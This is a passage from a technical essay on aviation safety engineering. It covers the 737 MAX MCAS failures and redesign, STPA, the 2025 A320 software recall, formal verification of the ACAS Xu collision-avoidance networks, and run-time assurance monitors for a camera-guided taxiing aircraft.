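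It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots mainly control pitch with the elevators, hinged surfaces on the stabiliser's rear edge that move with the control column. The stabiliser is more powerful than the elevators, and if it tilts far enough they cannot counteract it.

MCAS read the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A small vane on each side of the nose measures it, but MCAS used only one vane at a time. MCAS acted only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. When the angle passed a threshold, it moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, which took about nine seconds. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, or disable it with two cutout switches that disconnected the stabiliser's motor.

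But using the trim switches also reset MCAS. If the vane still gave a high reading five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS issued another full command from the stabiliser's current position. The software limited the size of each command but not the total movement from repeated commands.

### How one sensor came to be enough

Boeing's engineers had foreseen that MCAS might act when it should not. In their functional hazard assessment, they classed an unwanted command in normal flight as "major", even if it ran to its full extent. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined this reasoning in its recommendations of September 2019. Boeing had assumed that pilots would notice the movement and correct it at once. FlightGlobal's *Boeing wrongly assumed pilots would quickly trim out MCAS* reports that pilots were expected to pull back on the column, then trim away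 the force.

The classification determined the rest of the design. Because the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions, one vane was acceptable.

Boeing used a simulator to test its assumption about pilots, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the faulty vane that might cause it. A vane that reads too high also triggers the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and it can produce false warnings about speed and altitude. An airline crew would therefore have to diagnose several problems instead of the one that Boeing simulated.

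A Boeing document that a US House committee released in 2019 gave the typical pilot reaction time as four seconds, by which point MCAS would have moved the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees. According to the document, the failure became catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds. A hazard that rises two classes, from major to catastrophic, when the pilot takes a few seconds longer should not have been classed as major. A catastrophic classification would have ruled out relying on a single angle-of-attack vane.

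MCAS also became more powerful during development. In the first design, it could move the stabiliser by only about 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, so a faulty vane alone could not trigger it. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabiliser has less effect and must move further. Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, which removed the only independent check on the vane. It did not change MCAS's hazard classification. The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

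Boeing's engineers also considered repeated activation and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they expected the pilots to use trim to counter each command before the next one came. The same assumption about pilots supported the severity class, the use of a single sensor and the lack of a limit on repeated activation. Boeing had no other protection if the pilots did not respond as expected.

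### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302

On 28 October 2018, maintenance staff fitted a replacement left angle-of-attack vane to a Lion Air 737 MAX. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, so it read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, the stick shaker operated from take-off and MCAS pushed the nose down. The crew eventually used the cutout switches and flew on to Jakarta. Indonesia's accident investigation agency, KNKT, found in its *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019) that the crew's entry in the defect log was incomplete and that nobody repaired the fault.

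The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning as Flight 610, with a different crew. MCAS activated after they retracted the flaps. The captain countered it more than 20 times, but each correction reset it, allowing it to activate again. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the stabiliser moved further nose-down until neither pilot could hold the aircraft level. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A warning that the two vanes disagreed would have helped the crew, but on the 737 MAX that message worked only if the airline had bought an optional gauge.

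Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The FAA had concluded from the earlier Lion Air flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge could diagnose and handle the fault. The evidence for this was thin, since two crews had faced the fault in the same aircraft and only one had survived.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Its left vane soon read about 75 degrees, while the right one read about 15. The flight data in the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) show how quickly the lack of a total limit affected the flight. In the table, a lower number means the stabiliser is pushing the nose further down.

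| Time after first MCAS command | What happened | Stabiliser position, in units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | First MCAS command | 4.6 → 2.1 |
| 12 seconds | Pilots trim nose-up | 2.1 → 2.4 |
| 20 seconds | Second MCAS command | 2.4 → 0.4 |
| 28 seconds | Pilots trim nose-up | 0.4 → 2.3 |
| 41 seconds | Third MCAS command, after the crew had used the cutout switches | No effect |
| 3 minutes 11 seconds | Electric trim works again; pilots trim briefly nose-up | 2.1 → 2.3 |
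| 3 minutes 20 seconds | Last MCAS command | 2.3 → 1.0 |

The crew used the cutout switches, as the new procedure required, within about 40 seconds. By then the stabiliser was far out of position. The cutout had also disabled the electric trim, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They apparently switched the power back on to use the electric trim, which also reconnected MCAS, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

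Investigators disagree about the cause of the false reading and the role of the crew. The Ethiopian report attributes the reading to an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture. The NTSB (2023) considers that a bird most likely struck the vane, and says that the Ethiopian bureau paid too little attention to human performance. The NTSB (2022) had already taken the unusual step of publishing its comments, which it said it did because the Ethiopian report had left them out. The NTSB has a point about the crew, who left the engines near take-off power, which made the trim wheel harder to turn. But a design that is safe only if pilots manage speed, trim and several false warnings correctly within a minute leaves too little room for ordinary human error.

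### The limits added in 2020

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and approved a redesign on 18 November 2020. The redesign kept MCAS because the aircraft does not meet the handling rules without it. The FAA required that continued safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure. Boeing met this requirement by putting a separate limit on each stage of the fault.

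The software now compares the readings from both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for normal differences between the two sides of the fuselage. The difference on either accident aircraft would have been many times larger. When the vanes agree closely enough, the software uses the median of the two current readings and the value it last used, so a reading that jumps about has little effect. For example, if it last used 3 degrees and the vanes now read 2 and 7, it uses 3 again.

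MCAS is in a safe state when disabled, because pilots lose little more than some resistance in the control column during manoeuvres that airliners rarely make.

The comparison cannot protect an aircraft that has only one usable vane. If the electronics detect that one vane's circuit has failed, MCAS continues using the other, and a second fault in the same flight could still trigger it. The FAA considers this extremely improbable, and a second limit would restrict MCAS even then. MCAS may now act only once each time the angle of attack rises past the threshold, and it resets only after the angle has fallen well below that threshold. Pilots can interrupt the command, but doing so no longer allows MCAS to issue a new one. The total stabilizer movement it commands during the event cannot exceed 2.5 degrees.

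Finally, Boeing limited MCAS's authority across repeated activations. The software records the stabiliser's position when MCAS first activates. If the stabiliser moves too far from that position, the software disables MCAS while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level and manoeuvre it with the column alone. They do not need to trim, use the cutout switches or recognise what has failed. The FAA does not expect MCAS ever to reach this limit, given the other two.

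These limits work whatever the cause of a vane's false reading, whether bad calibration, a bird strike or an electrical fault, so the dispute about the Ethiopian vane has little bearing on whether the redesign is adequate.

Boeing and the FAA also repeated the safety analysis of the whole stabiliser system, and found a fault that had played no part in either crash. A failure in a single chip of a flight-control computer could drive the stabiliser and require the pilots to respond promptly. Each of the aircraft's two computers now checks the other's trim commands against its own calculation, and can block them after the two have disagreed for a total of one second. The review also found wires closer together than a 2007 rule allowed, and Boeing rerouted them in 12 places. The FAA put more than 60,000 hours of work into the review.

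### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued that lists of part failures miss an important class of accident. In the *STPA Handbook*, she holds that accidents can also come from unsafe interactions between components that have not failed. The *STPA Primer* calls these "component interaction accidents" and notes that design flaws can cause them. A failure modes and effects analysis starts with the ways each part might break, so it has no obvious place for a part that does exactly what a faulty specification requires.

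Thomas (2018) uses the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993 as an example in teaching material on Leveson's method. To prevent the crew from deploying the spoilers and reverse thrust in the air, the software first required evidence that the aircraft had landed, such as a load of 6.3 tonnes on the landing gear or spinning wheels. The aircraft touched down lightly on a wet runway, and its wheels slid on the water without turning properly. The reversers stayed locked for nine seconds, by which time the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tonnes.

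MCAS fits the objection less well, because both accidents began with a faulty sensor reading, which any competent list of failures would include. The software's response does fit, because it followed the requirements, including the reset after each pilot input. KNKT concluded that, given Boeing's mistaken assumptions about pilots, the single sensor had been "deemed appropriate and met all certification requirements". *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, a document on the US Senate commerce committee's website, however, treats the design problems that the FAA listed in 2020 as breaches of existing rules. If that is right, the rules were adequate and Boeing and the FAA misapplied them.

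Leveson's alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, that send commands and receive feedback. Finally, they use four headings to identify how each command could be unsafe. The table applies these headings to the MCAS nose-down command.

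| How a command can be unsafe | Example for MCAS |
|---|---|
| Absent when needed | The column feels too light near a stall and the pilot pulls too hard |
| Given when it creates a hazard | The angle of attack is normal, but the vane reads high |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | A new command begins while the pilots are recovering from the last |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The stabiliser moves further than the elevators can balance |

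In the last step, analysts look for reasons why a controller might issue such a command. A common reason is that the controller's model of the situation is wrong. The MCAS software relied on the reading from a single vane. The pilots are controllers too, and the Lion Air crew's model was incomplete because Boeing had left MCAS out of the flight manuals.

The second, third and fourth rows correspond to the three limits of 2020. This is some evidence that the method's questions are useful, but such a table is easy to fill in once the accident reports exist.

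Defenders of the established methods reply that Leveson's criticism applies to analyses that list broken parts, whereas aviation's analysis starts with functions. In its functional hazard assessment, Boeing did consider what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, whatever the cause, but reached the wrong answer. An STPA team that shared Boeing's confidence in pilots might have made the same mistake when deciding which scenarios were credible. The defenders add that STPA gives no failure rates, so it cannot show whether two sensors are enough, and that its results are only as complete as the analysts' diagram.

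The 2020 review partly supports this side because its functional hazard assessment, failure modes analysis and fault trees uncovered the chip fault before it hurt anyone. But those methods worked better when analysts applied them to the whole stabiliser system, including MCAS's interactions with neighbouring systems, which is much of what Leveson asks for. Her objection is strong against an analysis that examines each part separately, but weaker against a good functional analysis. MCAS mainly shows the danger of assuming that a person in the control loop will perform well. STPA requires analysts to examine that assumption, which is a good reason to use it first and calculate rates afterwards.

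### The Airbus A320 recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose dropped without a command from the crew. The drop lasted four to five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, BEA. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the descent. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's account, republished by NTSB Reports (2025), but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries.

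The suspected source was one of the two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which send commands to the elevators. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes JetBlue's fault report, which named ELAC 2. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), sent to airlines on 28 November, traced the problem to ELAC hardware running a recent software version, L104, which was vulnerable "in case of exposure to solar flares". Earlier versions were unaffected. Airbus warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move sharply enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

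High-energy particles can flip a stored bit from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, without damaging the chip. Designers have long known about these random failures. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the usual defences. Several channels perform the same calculation and outvote the one that is wrong. Memory can correct its own errors, although this does not protect the processor's internal registers. On the Airbus A380's landing gear, where Daniels worked on the software, the program also kept three copies of every critical value and restored any copy that differed from the others.

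A software update can therefore make an aircraft more vulnerable to radiation by weakening one of these defences. Daniels suspects L104 added a function that the other channel did not check, but calls this a guess. The solar explanation is also doubtful. Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* points out that there was no intense solar radiation on 30 October, and that a strong storm two weeks later caused no reported incidents. A bit flip is still possible, because cosmic rays arrive all the time. BEA thinks the nose probably dropped while control was switching between the two ELACs, so the fault may lie in the handover.

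Responsibility is unclear too. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that it was not responsible for the software behind the function (Hepher, 2025, *Airbus A320 repairs must be before next flight, bulletin shows*). Airbus's name for the modification that introduced L104 included the words "supporting safety beyond standard". In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor called it flabbergasting that "they got it right, developed the system further, and got it wrong". Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that a program's record does not automatically carry over to a changed version.

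The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA issued emergency directives on the day of Airbus's warning. Before the next passenger flight, airlines had to return each affected aircraft to the previous software version, L103+, or fit computers that already ran it. An aircraft could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Airbus (2025) announced on 1 December that fewer than 100 still needed the work. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the change would take three hours per aircraft and that about 550 aircraft on the US register might need it.

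| | 737 MAX and MCAS | A320 and L104 |
|---|---|---|
| Event that started the response | Crash with 189 deaths | Brief descent with 22 minor injuries |
| First mandatory action | After 9 days: a revised procedure for pilots | After 29 days: replace the software or computer before the next flight |
| Aircraft barred from flying passengers with the fault | After 135 days, following a second crash | After 29 days |
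| Technical remedy | Approved after about two years | Fitted to nearly all affected aircraft after 32 days |

The FAA acted sooner on the 737 MAX, but it initially left the faulty function in place and asked pilots to contain it. The A320 directive removed the suspect software while its exact fault was still unknown. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". It also allows newer computers approved by Airbus, so airlines do not have to keep L103+ indefinitely.

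Part of the difference was luck. The A320's autopilot kept the first known event small, and Airbus had an earlier version with a service record. Boeing had no such version to return to, because the 737 MAX had carried passengers only with MCAS. The only equally quick way to remove the hazard was to ground the fleet, which the FAA did only after the second crash.

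## ACAS Xu: proving limits on a small neural network

Boeing could add limits to MCAS because people had written its rules and could rewrite them. A neural network has no such rules, but it is a fixed calculation, so if the network is small, a computer can sometimes prove that certain outputs will never occur. Much of the research on such proofs has used the ACAS Xu networks, which steer unmanned aircraft away from collisions.

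The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a family of systems that detect aircraft on course to collide and recommend a manoeuvre. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and its horizontal logic recommends turns. Once a second, this logic takes seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the direction to it, its relative heading, the speed of each aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

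### A table too large for the aircraft

The designers derived the turning rules by optimisation rather than writing them by hand. They modelled an encounter as a series of uncertain steps and used dynamic programming to score every advisory in every state (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). The scores balance the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts. In flight, the system looks up the nearest state in the table and picks the advisory with the best score.

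The full ACAS Xu table is hundreds of gigabytes. After thinning it by a factor of 180, the designers still had 120 million states with five scores each, or more than 2 gigabytes. An ordinary laptop could hold that, but certifying new computer hardware for aircraft is slow and expensive, and older avionics would need something smaller than about 120 megabytes.

Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores. They gave a heavier penalty to errors that lowered the best advisory's score or raised another's, because a small error can change the advice when two scores are close. The network took up 2.4 megabytes and agreed with the table's advice in about 98 per cent of states, but it took 50 times as long to run. They reduced the running time by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time to lost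 vertical separation, so that only one has to run for any given state.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks and 1.47 × 10⁻⁴ with the table. These networks came from compression research and are not the certified product. Julian and colleagues wrote that the use of neural networks in certified safety-critical avionics was "unprecedented", and that simulation could not guarantee correct behaviour in every state. An engineer can, in principle, inspect every entry in a table, but not every possible input to a network.

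### Bounding a network's output

Each network that researchers later verified takes five numbers and passes them through six layers of 50 units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights and adds up the results and a constant. It then applies a rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A final layer then produces five scores, one for each possible advisory, and the system recommends the advisory with the lowest score.

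A network with one input and two units is enough to show how a proof works:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x), for x between 0 and 1

Suppose safety requires that y never exceed 1.5. Interval arithmetic computes bounds on each unit's output for the whole range of x at once. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so the method gives an upper bound of 2 for y.

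That bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. It adds the first unit's largest output, which occurs at x = 1, to the second unit's largest output, which occurs at x = 0. Splitting the range at x = 0.5 removes this impossible combination.

| Range of x | First unit | Second unit | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

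The output reaches 1 at both ends of the range, so 1 is the true bound. The requirement therefore holds for every value of x, including those nobody tests.

Splitting worked because it fixed each unit as either "on", passing its input through, or "off", giving zero. Once every unit is fixed, the network is a simple linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest value quickly. But each unit doubles the number of on-off patterns, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A computer checking a billion patterns per second would need more than 10⁷³ years to check them all.

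### How Reluplex avoids most of the cases

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to skip nearly all of these patterns. Their program searches for a violation of the requirement, which in the small example would be an x between 0 and 1 that makes y at least 1.5. If it proves that no such x exists, the requirement holds.

The program builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It gives each unit two variables, one for the value before the ReLU and one for the value after, and at first allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It finds values that satisfy the linear part of the problem, then repairs the units that violate the relation, one at a time. A repair may violate another constraint, which the program then repairs. It splits a unit into "on" and "off" cases only after repairing that unit five times.

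Each split also narrows the possibilities for other units. In the example, if the first unit is on, x must be at least 0.5, so 1 − 2x cannot be positive and the second unit must be off. That leaves y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1 and cannot reach 1.5. If the first unit is off, the second must be on, and y again cannot reach 1.5. The program has therefore examined two cases instead of four. In the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units fixed all the others. When the program meets a contradiction, it works out which earlier split caused it, so it can abandon a whole group of cases at once.

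Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, allowing four hours for each. The best of the five solvers answered three questions, and two answered none. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. But the researchers also proved that this kind of verification problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network.

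### Ten properties and one useful violation

The main experiment checked ten properties. Some applied to nearly all the networks and others to only one.

| | Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For a distant, much slower intruder, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1; violated by 35 | 23 hours |
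| 3 | For an intruder close ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 8 hours |
| 4 | For a slower intruder close ahead and moving away, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved | 3 hours |
| 5 | For a near intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6 | For an intruder at least 12,000 feet away and not ahead, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
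| 7 | With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8 | With large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| 9 | For a nearby intruder, the advice is "strong left" even if it was previously "weak right" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10 | For an intruder at least 36,000 feet away and not ahead, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

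Each property is a set of numerical ranges with a condition on the scores. In property 3, "close ahead" means 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead. The intruder must be flying almost directly towards the aircraft at 960 feet per second or more, and the aircraft must be flying at 980 feet per second or more. The proof covers every combination of values within those ranges.

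The violation of property 8 was a real defect. Reluplex produced an input for which the network's advice was inconsistent with the table's. Simulations had already shown signs of the discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 violations of property 2 were due to a mistake in the property. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable.

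Katz and colleagues also tested, at five chosen points, whether changing each of the network's five inputs by at most δ could change the advisory. For one of these points, Reluplex found such a change for δ = 0.05 and proved that there was none for δ = 0.025. Checking all possible points at once requires two linked copies of the network, and Reluplex could do this only for small networks.

### From days to seconds

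Later verifiers are much faster, mainly because they use tighter bounds than plain intervals. They bound each undecided ReLU above and below with straight lines. In the small example, the upper lines are x for the first unit and 1 − x for the second. Adding these gives y ≤ x + (1 − x) = 1, which is the exact answer, without any splitting. An interval gives only the range of each unit's output, but the lines also show how that output depends on x, which rules out the impossible combination.

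Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools in this annual competition answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, which cover the same ten properties, within the limit of 116 seconds per question. Most answers took a few seconds. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Property 1 holds for all 45 networks, including the four that Reluplex could not settle. Property 7, on which Reluplex also ran out of time, is false, and the fastest tool found a violation in less than a second.

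### When the verifier is wrong

The reliability of a proof about a network depends on the program that produced it. The network's units are defined over exact real numbers, but computers round almost every result. Reluplex performs millions of steps, so its rounding errors can build up. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error after every 5,000 steps and restored the equations if it exceeded one in a million. They admitted that these checks increased confidence in the answers but did not guarantee that they were correct.

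Reluplex reported that property 2 held for one of the 36 networks it checked. In the 2026 competition, at least five tools found that the property holds for two of those networks. So one of the 35 violations Reluplex reported was probably false, because of rounding or a small difference in how the researchers encoded the question.

Errors remain common in newer tools. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers scored as incorrect, although this includes failing to supply a valid example of a violation. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and the runner-up had none, even though its developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it in two months.

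A claimed proof is harder to check than a claimed violation, which anyone can check by running the network on the input. On a set of 200 questions about small image networks called vision transformers, one tool reported proofs for all 200, while the competition's winner reported only 123. The organisers accepted all 200 proofs because no tool found a violation, but that doesn't show that the proofs are correct, though they may well be.

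Engineers can guard against rounding errors by requiring a margin between the proven bound and the limit. In the small example, the bound of 1 is so far below the limit of 1.5 that no plausible rounding error matters. A margin helps less when a property compares two scores that may be almost equal. A stronger remedy is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. Katz and colleagues suggested this in 2017, and Ladner and colleagues still describe it as a long-term goal for the competition. Until verifiers can do this, using several written independently is sensible, though they could share mistakes, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did.

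### From one decision to a whole encounter

Even a flawless proof of property 3 does little to show whether the aircraft will survive. Under the property's conditions, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they will meet or pass each other in less than a second. The proof shows that the network recommends a turn, but a turn that late can hardly help.

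All ten properties concern a single decision. Closed-loop verification also includes the aircraft's motion throughout the encounter, as each advisory changes its heading and therefore the next set of inputs. Bak and Tran (2022) attempted this for the full range of speeds and directions in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed every advisory immediately, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system.

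The method works backwards from a near mid-air collision, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation at the same height. It divides all such collisions into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, the program calculates where the aircraft could have been one second earlier under each possible advisory, then runs the networks to check whether they would have given that advisory there. It repeats this second by second. If a search reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, the program has found an encounter that starts safely and ends in a collision. If every search runs out of possible earlier positions before reaching that distance, no such encounter exists.

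To keep the number of cases finite, the program rounds the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the network. A collision found with rounding might not occur without it, so Bak and Tran replayed each candidate on the original networks. They usually found a genuine collision in less than a minute. In several encounters, a slow aircraft turned as soon as a fast intruder came into range but could not get clear. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into danger. A system that lowers the average risk of collision can still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

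Simulation is a poor way to find such encounters. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same height, and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. None involved an aircraft flying faster than about 452 feet per second, although the backward search had found a collision at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different heights, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch.

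The method could also prove safety, but only for the rounded system and under narrow conditions. If the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, no encounter covered by the assumptions leads to a collision. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 964 feet per second, slightly below that range, the original networks can lead to a collision.

These results show that the networks are unsafe in some encounters, but they do not show that compression caused the problem. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, and the table might fail in the same encounters. An intruder that is much faster than the aircraft may be impossible to avoid whatever the advice, though this explanation is less convincing for the encounter in which the aircraft turned back into danger.

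### Keeping the table where the network is unproved

Bak and Tran suggest that rounding a network's inputs could make certification easier, because the network then "behaves like a large lookup table". Engineers could check every possible input by running the network, whatever its size or design, though its advice would be slightly less precise.

A hybrid design would instead keep part of the original table. Engineers would use a verifier to try to prove, for each cell of the table, that the network gives the table's advice throughout the cell. They could delete any cell for which the proof succeeds. In flight, a short conventional program would check whether the aircraft is in a proved cell, then use the network if it is and the table if it isn't. Unlike a run-time monitor, this program would rely on a map of proved cells that engineers had completed beforehand.

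By a rough calculation, the proofs would have to cover about 96 per cent of the table. A map with one bit for each of the 120 million states takes 15 megabytes, and the networks take nearly 3, which leaves space for only about 4 per cent of the table within the limit of 120 megabytes. The first, single network disagreed with the table in 2 per cent of states. Proofs would also fail in many cells where the advice changes, because the network's boundary is unlikely to follow the edge of a cell exactly. The target is demanding but not obviously out of reach, especially if engineers compress what remains of the table.

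The objection that someone still has to write the property does not apply to the hybrid, because the table serves as a complete specification. But the hybrid's advice cannot be safer than the table's, and it would discard the network's improvements on the table. In one simulated encounter that Julian and colleagues describe, the network avoided a near collision by alerting the aircraft seven seconds earlier than the table did.

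### How large a network verifiers can handle

Verifiers can now handle some networks far larger than those for ACAS Xu. One question set in the 2026 competition uses VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, about 10,000 times as many as a single ACAS Xu network. The winning tool proved all 18 properties in the set. Successors to Reluplex include *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

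However, the difficulty of verifying a network depends at least as much on how far the inputs may vary as on the number of weights. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's behaviour fixed. Another set uses traffic-sign classifiers with fewer than 2 million weights but allows every pixel to change slightly. No tool proved any of that set's 45 properties, and the best tool found violations of 36.

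Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for two networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. The more accurate one classified 85 per cent of test images correctly, but the verifier could guarantee the answer for only 60 per cent when each pixel's brightness might change by up to 2 steps out of 255. The other classified 84 per cent correctly, with a guarantee for 66 per cent. Even the second network therefore had no guarantee for about a third of ordinary images, under changes too small for most people to notice, which is far from what a driverless car needs.

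### Why "is this a pedestrian?" resists proof

The main obstacle to proving that a camera system recognises pedestrians is defining "pedestrian" in terms of the system's inputs, and faster verifiers will not remove it. The inputs to ACAS Xu are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can define "close ahead" as a range for each. The input to VGG-16 is 150,528 brightness values, and nobody knows how to write ranges or equations for them that include every image of a pedestrian and exclude everything else. Such a formula would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the network would be unnecessary. Goodloe raised the same problem about specifying a hummingbird.

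For most image questions in the competition, researchers therefore start with a photograph whose correct label they know and ask instead whether small changes to its pixels can change the network's answer. Proving that they cannot is useful because such changes do fool many networks. But a pedestrian who turns round or opens an umbrella changes the pixels far more than these proofs allow, and a proof about one photograph does not apply to a photograph of another pedestrian.

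Some researchers have tried to describe more realistic changes. One competition benchmark tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves. The tools proved 93 of the 100 properties, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another approach uses a second neural network to generate the images. In one set of questions, the generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and four other numbers control the surroundings. The verifier then has only five inputs to consider, and it is easy to specify that the network's distance estimate must be close to the chosen distance. The best tools proved eight of these 21 properties and found violations of 12. Using a generator restores a meaningful specification, but the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw. If its training photographs included no one pushing a bicycle,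 the proof may not cover that case either, and the result would not show the gap.

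## Monitoring a learned controller: an aircraft that taxis by camera

Engineers cannot prove that a network steering by camera will always judge an aircraft's position correctly, but they can limit what happens when it is wrong. Instruments other than the camera can measure how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and a simple program can stop the aircraft before it reaches the edge of the pavement. Engineers call this *run-time assurance* because the protection works during operation and does not depend on proving the controller safe beforehand.

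### A simple controller in reserve

The classic design is the *Simplex architecture*. A primary controller, which does not have to be proven safe, steers the aircraft in normal conditions. A run-time monitor checks the aircraft's state, the controller's commands or both. When the monitor detects danger, a switch replaces the primary controller with a backup, which may do nothing more than brake. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper and quote a later summary of the idea, "using simplicity to control complexity".

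The protection does not depend on how the primary controller works. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the protection therefore gets no harder to verify as that controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not verify the protection again when they change the controller. This is useful for neural networks, which developers may retrain many times.

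A monitor can also make the testing feasible. Suppose a network steers towards the edge once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor and backup fail to stop the aircraft on one such occasion in 10,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the aircraft leaves the taxiway at a rate of:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour directly would take 30 million hours without a failure. Testing the parts separately would take about 3,000 hours for the network and 30,000 simulated emergencies for the protection.

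Hobbs and colleagues also describe a gentler design, a filter that changes each command only as much as safety requires. An aircraft heading for the edge would steer back slightly and keep moving. However, the filter needs a good model of how the aircraft responds to steering, while a backup that only brakes can use a simpler one.

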